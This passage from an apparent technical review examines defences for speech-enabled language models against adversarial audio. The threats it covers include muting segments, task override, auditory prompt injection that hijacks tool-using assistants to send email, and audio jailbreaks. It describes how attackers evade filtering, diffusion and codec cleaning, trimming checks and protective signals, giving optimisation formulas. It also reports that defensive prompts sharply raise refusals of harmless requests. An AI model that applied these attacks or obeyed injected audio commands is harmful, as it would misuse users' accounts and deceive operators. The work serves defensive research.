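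How much false alarms matter depends on how the operator responds to them. Blocking 4% of customers is unacceptable for most services, but asking the same 4% to confirm an email before the assistant sends it is much less disruptive. Users who only want a summary wouldn't notice the detector.

### Cleaning with filters, noise and diffusion

*De-AntiFake* (2025) divides audio cleaning into transformation and reconstruction. Transformation alters the recording with methods such as filtering, compression and smoothing, while reconstruction uses a generative model to rebuild it. The paper describes transformation as easy to use but ineffective. Published test results are more mixed, and in many of the tests the attacker didn't know about the cleaning.

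Wong and Shen tried to protect the smallest English-only Whisper model from a muting segment. Without a defence, the segment muted every recording. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, reduced this to 37% of recordings with a cut-off at 6,500 hertz and 35% at 7,000 hertz. The word error rate on clean recordings barely changed, but it was already 57%, so a small loss of accuracy might not have shown. Mu-law compression, which telephone systems use to store samples with fewer bits, had no effect on the attack.

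The filter results are also erratic. A cut-off at 5,000 hertz removes more of the sound than one at 7,000, yet the attack still muted 55% of recordings, more than with the higher cut-off. If the attack depended on a single band of high frequencies, the stricter filter should have worked at least as well. Part of the pattern may be chance, as with their other results. They didn't test an adaptive attack, which would be easy to build because gradients pass through a filter.

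Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested whether cleaning audio stops an attack on Qwen2-Audio in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They computed a sound that makes the model write a wake phrase, and optimised it to work even after being played on a laptop and recorded on a phone. Noise reduction at full strength lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 70% for the original file and to 0% for the phone recording. At 75% strength or less, it had no effect on either. Changing the sampling rate by a fifth always stopped the attack in the phone recording but never in the original file. A defence that works in a playback test may therefore fail when the attacker can upload a file.

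These percentages come from ten outputs sampled from the model for what appears to be a single adversarial sound, so they don't measure how often cleaning would stop a new adversarial sound. Sadasivan and colleagues don't report how the cleaning affects ordinary speech.

Diffusion cleaning adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, with each diffusion step adding more. A neural network trained to remove noise then reconstructs the speech. Kühne and colleagues tested this defense with DeepSpeech on 900 recordings they had attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method. The table shows the results for sentences of three to four seconds. Accuracy is 100% minus the character error rate.

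| Diffusion steps | Attack succeeds | Accuracy, clean speech | Accuracy, attacked speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | 86.0% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 75.7% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 67.3% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 55.8% | 46.2% |

Kühne and colleagues conclude that two cleaning steps defend completely against the attack, which is true if the attacker needs the model to write a chosen phrase. Most characters in the cleaned transcripts are still wrong, however, so an attacker who only wants to spoil the transcript would still succeed. One step seems the better choice, because it stops nearly all the attacks and lowers accuracy on clean audio by little more than half as much as two steps do. Kühne and colleagues didn't redesign the attack to get past the cleaning.

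They also used diffusion to detect attacks. They transcribed each recording before and after cleaning, and flagged it if the two transcripts differed by more than a threshold. This caught 94% to 98% of attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of clean recordings, because cleaning changes their transcripts too. On a consumer graphics card, the check took two to eight seconds per recording, which is too slow for a live conversation.

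Adding noise may provide more protection than the reconstruction that follows it. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) found that most of the protection in its tests came from the noise. Its method learns which noise to add to each recording and makes reconstruction optional. However, speaker verification only has to decide whether two voices match, so it can tolerate noise that would obscure words.

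Noise alone is a less promising defence for speech LLMs. *SPIRIT* (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks on Qwen2-Audio. Random noise and a standard noise-removal program did notably worse than activation patching, which replaces a small share of the values inside the network while it runs. Patching 5% of the values in the language model blocked most attacks without making its answers less useful. Only operators who run the model themselves can use patching, because it acts inside the model. It may also not work against attacks that request something the model would normally do, such as sending an ordinary email.

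### Why compression looked like a good defence

Compression was the strongest defence in the tests by Sadasivan and colleagues. They passed the adversarial sound through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio and rebuilds it. At up to 12 kilobits per second, the attack never worked. At 24 kilobits per second, which preserves more detail, the original adversarial file still worked half the time.

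Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, measured the effect on transcription more thoroughly. They perturbed 1,000 audiobook recordings to raise the error rate as much as possible, then compressed the recordings before transcribing them. The table gives word error rates for a small Whisper model and for wav2vec 2.0, an older recogniser from Meta. EnCodec, DAC and Mimi are neural codecs.

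| Recording | Compression | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attacked | none | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attacked | MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attacked | Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attacked | EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attacked | DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attacked | Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

MP3 and Opus harmed wav2vec 2.0's performance more than the attack did. Both ran at very low bitrates, where they discard much of the speech. The neural codecs preserved speech better at similar bitrates. With Mimi, Whisper's error rate on attacked speech was only 3.7 percentage points above its rate on clean, uncompressed speech. Mimi presumably raises the error rate on clean speech by no more than that.

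In these tests, the attacker didn't know about the compression. A neural codec approximates each piece of sound with an entry from a codebook, then approximates the remaining error with an entry from a second codebook, and so on. More codebooks preserve more of the speech but also more of the perturbation, so an intermediate number seemed best. Choosing entries also blocks the attacker's gradient, as it does in speech LLMs that use discrete tokens.

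Prescott and colleagues therefore compared two adaptive attacks. The first passes the gradient straight through the codec, as if the codec left the audio unchanged. This attack was weak, which made the defence look better than it was. The second computes the perturbation with weighted mixtures of codebook entries, much as AudioHijack does. Against this attack, the advantage of an intermediate number of codebooks largely disappeared. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for the mixing, so an attacker who searched for the most damaging schedule might do better still.

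An adaptive attack can fail because the cleaning removes the perturbation or because the attacker's gradient is poor, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence that the cleaning works when the attack itself is good.

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, took a different route around compression. Many perturbations consist largely of detail that codecs discard. Roh and colleagues instead alter the internal representation that EnCodec computes from a recording, and then decode it back into sound. The changes therefore lie in the part of the sound that codecs preserve. While optimising, they also compress the sound with Opus at varying bitrates:

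minimise −log P(t | C_b(D(z + δ)), p), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

Here t is the attacker's text, p is the written prompt, z is EnCodec's representation of the carrier, D is EnCodec's decoder and C_b is Opus compression at bitrate b. The attacker needs white-box access to the speech LLM. The limit ε applies to EnCodec's internal values, not loudness, so the change may be easy to hear.

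Across three speech LLMs and three uses, including a bank's telephone agent and a job-interview screener, the attacker's text appeared in 85.5% of trials on average after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. An ordinary perturbation of the waveform, optimised against the same compression, reached at most 26%. Roh and colleagues hadn't used MP3 or AAC compression in the optimisation, but the attack still had success rates of up to 100% after MP3 and 84% after AAC. AAC stopped more of the attacks hidden in speech than of those hidden in music.

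When Roh and colleagues left the Opus codec out of the optimisation, no attack worked after compression at 32 kilobits per second or less. About 88% of the perturbation's energy lies below 4,000 hertz, where codecs use most of their capacity. A low-pass filter at 7,000 hertz, like the one that partly protected Whisper, would remove little of that energy.

Compression still makes attacks harder for people who reuse older methods, and many services compress audio anyway, but an operator can't rely on it to stop attacks.

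### Cheap consistency checks

Attacks on multi-task speech models often produce an output that doesn't fit the recording or the request, and an operator can look for this mismatch without analysing the sound in detail. No published study seems to have tested the checks below as defences against these attacks. The evidence for them comes from measurements made for other purposes.

| Check | Attack it should reveal | Evidence so far | How an attacker could avoid it |
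|---|---|---|---|
| Speech is present but the output is empty | Muting | Inferred from tests of muting | Leave some words in the transcript |
| The output is in the wrong language | Task override or untranslated speech | Inferred from the scores used to measure these attacks | Keep the expected language and change the content |
| The result changes when the opening seconds are cut | A universal segment in front of the speech | Inferred, with one related test of shifting the sound in time | Place the segment later |
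| A second model gives a different result | Most attacks made for one model | Proposed but untested | Optimise for both models |

The empty-output check needs a voice activity detector such as Silero, which *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) tried against backdoors in Whisper. The best evidence that the check works against muting is that Whisper's built-in detector never reported "no speech" for the recordings that Raina and colleagues attacked, so comparing its output with the transcript would have exposed every muted one.

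False alarms should also be rarer than with most of the detectors above. In Wong and Shen's filter experiment, Whisper returned nothing for 1.5% of unattacked recordings, and in their other tests it always returned something for unattacked recordings. Even at the 1.5% rate, a service with 1,000 muted recordings in a million would get about 15,000 false alarms, so about 6% of its alarms would be correct. That is slightly better than the attention classifier, and it takes almost no extra computation.

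Shortened transcripts are harder to catch. At an ordinary reading speed of 2.5 words per second, 43 words take about 17 seconds. If the attack leaves 25 of them, as it did on average when it failed to mute Whisper medium, the apparent speaking rate would be 1.5 words per second. Some people speak that slowly, especially with pauses, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attack would flag their speech too.

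The language check compares the language of the output with the one the operator expects. Raina and Gales used a language detector to score task override on French speech. That detector would have caught nearly all the successful attacks, because Whisper switched to English almost completely or not at all. Qwen2-Audio is harder to check because it often answers in English when the user asks for French, even without an attack. Alarms raised by these answers are still useful, since the user got the wrong language and the operator can run the request again.

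The operator also has to know which language to expect. They should get this from the user's setting or a separate program, because an attacker can make the model detect the wrong language.

To test for a universal segment, the operator can process the recording again without its first few seconds and compare the two outputs where they overlap. The cut has to be longer than the segment, which can last several seconds in attacks on speech LLMs. Wu and colleagues put their segment after the speech, so the operator would also have to cut the end. AudioHijack doesn't use a separate segment, so this test doesn't apply to it.

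Wong and Shen tested whether a muting attack still works when the adversarial segment isn't at the start of the recording. Inserted at 0.5 seconds, the segment muted 8% of recordings on Whisper's small English-only model and 0.5% on the tiny one, compared with over 97% on both when placed at the start. But inserted at 1.5 seconds, it muted 91% on the tiny model. An attacker who tries several positions may therefore find one where the attack still works after a short trim.

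Cutting also shifts the remaining sound in time, which might disrupt perturbations that cover the whole recording. Sadasivan and colleagues found that adversarial sounds optimised without time shifts stopped working when shifted, but those optimised with random shifts kept working. These results are direct evidence both for the idea behind the check and for a way round it.

Raina and colleagues suggest transcribing the audio with several models. An audio segment that mutes one model rarely mutes another, but one of theirs muted two Whisper models, so the operator should choose models that differ as much as possible. The operator can't compare the wording of speech LLMs' free-form answers as directly, but can check whether the models select the same tool.

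Any check that runs a model twice needs a baseline, because the output of many speech LLMs is partly random. A tester should first run clean, uncut recordings through the same model twice and measure how often the results differ. If a clean recording leads to a tool call in one run but not the other, a difference after cutting a recording is weak evidence of an attack.

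## Training and system design that limit the damage

Some adversarial audio will get past detectors and cleaning. Operators can limit the damage by training the model to behave normally on such audio and by restricting what its output can cause. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) finds that most work on defending these models is about jailbreaks.

### Adversarial training, step by step

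Adversarial training attacks a model while it is still learning and teaches it the right response to each attack. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, applied it to two speech LLMs, whose language models have 0.8 and 3 billion weights. They paired each harmful spoken question with one written reply that complies and one that refuses. To attack the larger model, they changed the recording in 50 small steps, each of which makes the complying reply more likely:

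xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − α · sign(∇ ℓ(f(xᵢ), y_comply))

Here f is the model in its current state, ℓ measures how far its output is from the complying reply, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every sample value moves by the same amount. Alexos and colleagues then adjusted the weights so that the model would refuse when given the attacked recording. They alternated this with training on harmless questions and helpful answers, which keeps the model useful. Each round needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

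The attacks account for most of the cost. An ordinary training example takes one gradient computation, while an attacked one takes 51. With 6,600 harmful questions and 160,000 harmless ones, a pass through both sets takes

6,600 × 51 + 160,000 ≈ 497,000

gradient computations, about three times as many as without attacks. The cost stayed manageable because the harmful questions amounted to only four hours of speech, and because Alexos and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

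The table shows how often the larger model gave safe answers to harmful questions. Safety tuning uses the same harmful questions and refusals, but without attacks.

| Training | Safe answers, no attack | Safe answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers only | 59.1% | 12.1% |
| Safety tuning | 97.0% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training | 100.0% | 71.2% |

Safety tuning seems almost sufficient only when nobody attacks the model. Adversarial training helps, but the 71.2% of answers judged safe under attack is probably an overestimate. A language model judged the answers, and in a check against human labels it recognised only 65% of the unsafe ones. If it never labelled a safe answer unsafe, the true share of unsafe answers under attack would be 0.288/0.65, or about 44%, instead of 29%. The test also used only 66 questions, and because all of them were harmful, it doesn't show whether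 the model now refuses more harmless questions.

The amount of harmless training data mattered a great deal. With 25,000 harmless questions instead of 160,000, the larger model gave safe answers under attack only 18.2% of the time, a lower rate than with safety tuning. The smaller model did best with 50,000 questions, but its rate of safe answers was still only 33.3%.

### Why robustness to one segment need not cover another

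Nobody seems to have published a test of adversarial training against muting or task override. To defend against universal segments, the trainer would have to solve

minimise over θ: max over a in A of the average over j of ℓ(f_θ(a ⊕ xⱼ), yⱼ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, yⱼ is the normal output for recording xⱼ, and A is the set of segments considered during training. The trainer looks for the worst segment in A, trains the model to ignore it, and repeats. The model has no reason to become robust to segments outside A.

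A segment can fall outside A because of its length alone. Even without special training, Qwen2-Audio resists the shortest muting segments Ma and colleagues tried, but not the longer ones. The attacker's goal matters too, because a model that has learned not to produce the end token first can still start its output with an English word, which is all task override requires at that point.

Testing with an old muting segment can also make the defence look successful when it isn't. Muting segments transfer poorly between models, so one made before retraining may fail afterwards simply because the weights have changed. The tester has to compute a new segment on the retrained model. Computing one for Whisper medium took 8.4 hours on an A100. Doing this from scratch in each of 50 training rounds would take 420 hours, although starting from the previous segment could save time.

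### Other ways to make a model refuse

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, leave the model's weights unchanged and add a fixed protective signal to the spectrogram of every recording. They compute this signal much as an attacker would compute a universal perturbation, but with a refusal as the target output. To avoid disturbing normal speech, they give each frequency band f the score

s_f = g_f(refusal) / (g_f(transcription) + ε)

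Each g is the average size of the gradient in that band for the task in brackets, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The signal uses only the 48 of 128 bands with the highest scores, where it affects refusals most and transcription least. Using all 128 bands raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.9% to 26.9%, while using 48 raised it to 8.7%.

Across six jailbreaks and four models, the protective signal lowered the average attack success rate from 41.6% to 14.6%. It worked best against attacks that optimise the audio, such as AdvWave, whose success rate fell from 53.5% to 4.6%. The rate for an attack that reads persuasive wording aloud fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%. The 4.6% in the paper's abstract is for AdvWave alone. When the attacker included the protective signal in the optimisation, AdvWave succeeded against Llama-Omni in about two thirds of trials, compared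 with 2.9% when the attacker didn't know about the signal.

Several other defences act inside the model. *SARSteer* shifts the model's activations towards refusal. It reports that steering methods designed for text fail on audio because text and audio produce very different activations. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues) changes how the model represents requests, because ordinary safety tuning makes it refuse too many harmless ones. *AEGIS* (2026) uses the model's internal signals as a safeguard. On each of three jailbreak benchmarks, it reduced Qwen2-Audio's unsafe answers to 2% or less without training on that benchmark.

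| Defence | What it changes | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Alexos and colleagues | Weights | Jailbreaks |
| Tuning by Yang and colleagues | Weights | Harmful requests |
| Protective signal by Jin and colleagues | Input | Jailbreaks |
| *SARSteer*, *SPIRIT*, *AEGIS* | Processing inside the model | Harmful requests and jailbreaks |
| Warning prompt by Chen and colleagues | Prompt | Auditory prompt injection |

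None of these tests included muting or task override, and only the warning prompt was tested against injection by a third party. Defences that work against jailbreaks may not stop hijacking, because a hijacked assistant usually does things it is allowed to do. A defence that makes refusals more likely could even help an attacker who wants the assistant to refuse an ordinary request, as in one version of AudioHijack.

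### Warning prompts

A warning prompt takes little effort to try. Chen and colleagues wrote one for Voxtral-Mini that describes auditory prompt injection, gives one example each of a normal and a hijacked exchange, and tells the model to ignore injected instructions. The behaviour rate fell by less than 0.07 for most misbehaviours, but it fell further for refusing ordinary requests and delivering phishing links.

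These exceptions have little in common, since a refusal can take almost any wording while a link has to be exact, so it's hard to say how the warning affected the model. Its weak effect elsewhere is less surprising, because Chen and colleagues optimised the audio to work with many different requests, and the warning only adds text around the request. They also optimised the audio without the warning, but an attacker who expected one could include it.

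Warnings work better against jailbreaks, but they also make models refuse more harmless requests. In a test of ten models, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* found that a defensive prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. The harmless requests came from a jailbreak benchmark, so the models would probably refuse everyday requests less often.

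The benefit also varies with the language. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) used a prompt with three examples of harmful questions and safe answers. On Qwen2-Audio, the prompt lowered jailbreak success by 5.5 percentage points in German and 19.9 in Italian. Another model, MiniCPM, did not consistently benefit.

For transcription, reminding a model to behave responsibly can do more harm than good. When Jin and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio such a reminder, its word error rate on ordinary audiobooks rose from 6.9% to 33.1%. They suspect the model started refusing to transcribe normal speech. The same reminder hardly affected Lyra-Base, so operators have to measure the effect on the model they use.

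The prompt's wording also has to fit the attack. One prompt from Hou and colleagues tells the model to ignore background noise and respond to meaningful speech. This suits the noise attack it was written for, but not an injected command, which is also meaningful speech.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source instead of describing the attack in a prompt. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) gives system and user instructions the highest rank, the material to be processed a lower one, and the model's own response the lowest. Developers can use special tokens to mark where the instructions and the material begin, or add a learned vector to each token to represent its rank. The paper proposes supplying the rank again in the model's intermediate layers. Developers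 then train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to use the ranks.

These experiments used text, and there seems to be no published test on a speech LLM. The idea is easy to adapt to uploaded recordings, because the software can track which vectors came from the file and mark them all as material. Voice chat is harder because the user's request and the material may arrive in the same stream.

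Giving the model's own responses the lowest rank could help against AudioHijack, which often makes the model write a sentence agreeing to an action and then relies on the model to carry it out. A model trained to give its earlier text little authority might write the sentence but not act on it. This would not help when the attack makes the model write a complete tool call, because the call can run without the model following any further instruction. An attacker with the model's weights could also optimise the audio with the rank markers in place.

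### What software outside the model can enforce

Training only makes misbehaviour less likely, whereas the surrounding software can block an action whatever the model writes. For an unwanted email, the risk is

P(sent) = P(model writes the call) × P(software allows it) × P(user approves it)

Adversarial audio mainly affects the first factor. In the calendar test, Chen and colleagues made Ultravox-v5 complete the attack in 95% of trials. If the software asked the user before sending each email and one user in ten approved the attacker's email, the attack would succeed in about 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%, of trials.

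Voxtral-Mini tends to ask before it sends email, which suggests that confirmation can interrupt an attack, but the attack often succeeded anyway because the model determines whether to ask. The software should therefore ask every time and show the email's actual recipient and content, since a hijacked model might misstate them. The user should answer on a screen, where nearby audio can't supply the approval.

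Confirmation works less well for frequent actions, because users get used to approving them. Narrow permissions reduce how often the assistant has to ask. If an assistant can read the calendar or send email in a session, but not both, it can't email out calendar entries it has just read. Web access needs limits too, because a search query or web address can carry private text to an attacker.

To treat a recording as data, the software can process it in a separate session without tools and show the result as plain text. It must refuse to run any tool call from that session, even if the prompt lists no tools, because the attacker may supply the complete call. The result should also stay out of the session that has tools, since an instruction hidden in it could take effect there. If the user wants to email a summary, the software can attach it without the tool-using model reading it.

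Setting Whisper's task token doesn't guarantee that the model will perform that task. Raina and Gales overrode the token using only the audio. Using a recogniser that can only transcribe rules out translation attacks. English-only Whisper models come close to this, although muting attacks still work on them.

A speaker check compares the voice giving a command with the user's voice. It could stop a stranger from giving commands through the user's microphone, but it is of little use for meeting recordings, where other voices are expected. A cloned voice might also pass the check. In the backdoor study, cloned speech helped train Whisper to respond to the victim's real voice, so the cloned and real voices must have been similar in ways a model can use. None of the studies of auditory prompt injection described here tested a speaker check.

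### Is a transcription pipeline safer?

In a pipeline, the language model receives only the transcript, which removes some attacks and changes others.

| Attack | End-to-end speech LLM | Transcription pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Muting | Works | Still works on the recogniser |
| Task override | Works | Impossible if the recogniser can only transcribe |
| Overlong output | Often reaches the length limit | Weaker on Whisper in tests |
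| Hidden text or tool call | Can go straight into the reply | Has to pass through the transcript as words |
| Plainly spoken command | Success varies widely | Remains, and may work better |
| Jailbreak by accent or emotion | Works on some models | Largely removed, because the transcript omits them |
| Backdoor in the recogniser | Does not apply to models without one | Remains |

Replacing audio with a transcript could have a large effect on jailbreaks. The strongest attack in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* tries different ways of speaking a request, including other accents, emotions and languages, until one works, and it succeeded for 45.8% of harmful requests. A transcript discards accent and emotion but preserves the language and wording.

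Transcribing speech before passing it to a language model helps against auditory prompt injection mainly because the operator can apply methods designed for text, such as ranking instructions, to the transcript. An attacker can still optimise audio to make the recogniser write a command, but this requires the recogniser's weights instead of the speech LLM's, and it leaves the command in a log.

But written commands can be more effective than spoken ones, as Zhang and colleagues found with instructions hidden in documents. A pipeline turns all speech into text, so it might make a plainly spoken command more dangerous. Chen and colleagues attacked only end-to-end models, so their results can't show whether a pipeline reduces the overall risk. For an agent with powerful tools, a readable transcript is probably worth the delay and the loss of tone of voice, if the software treats the transcript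 as untrusted.

### Defences for two systems

If a service captions uploaded interviews in the speaker's language and has no tools, permissions and confirmation don't matter, and a warning prompt could only add errors. The operator should choose a recogniser that can't translate, which removes task override, and take the language from the uploader's settings. Muting would still be possible, but if a speech detector finds speech and the transcript is empty, the software can send the recording to an unrelated recogniser. If 1.5% of unattacked recordings give an empty transcript, as in the filter test by Wong and Shen, a second recogniser of similar size would add about 1.5% to the computing. Adversarial training is a lower priority, because it takes a lot of computing and its effect on muting is unknown.

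The main remaining risk for this service is a caption that looks normal but omits or changes words. Deaf viewers, who depend most on the captions, can't compare them with the sound. For interviews where a missing "not" would matter, a person still needs to check the captions against the recording.

A voice agent that takes spoken requests, summarises recordings and sends email needs different defences. Recordings should go to a session without tools, and links in the summaries should not be clickable. Live requests can go through a pipeline, so that the operator has a transcript for each tool call. The software should let the agent send an email only after the user has approved the recipient and text on a screen. A list of known contacts is a poor substitute, because an attacker who took part in the user's meeting may well be on it. If the operator runs the model, an attention-based detector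 can add some protection, but an attacker who knows about it can partly evade it.

With these limits, an attacker can no longer send an email just by hijacking the model. The attacker can still falsify the summary, for example by replacing the account number for a payment agreed in the meeting. The user might then copy the false number into an email and approve the email, and every permission check would pass.
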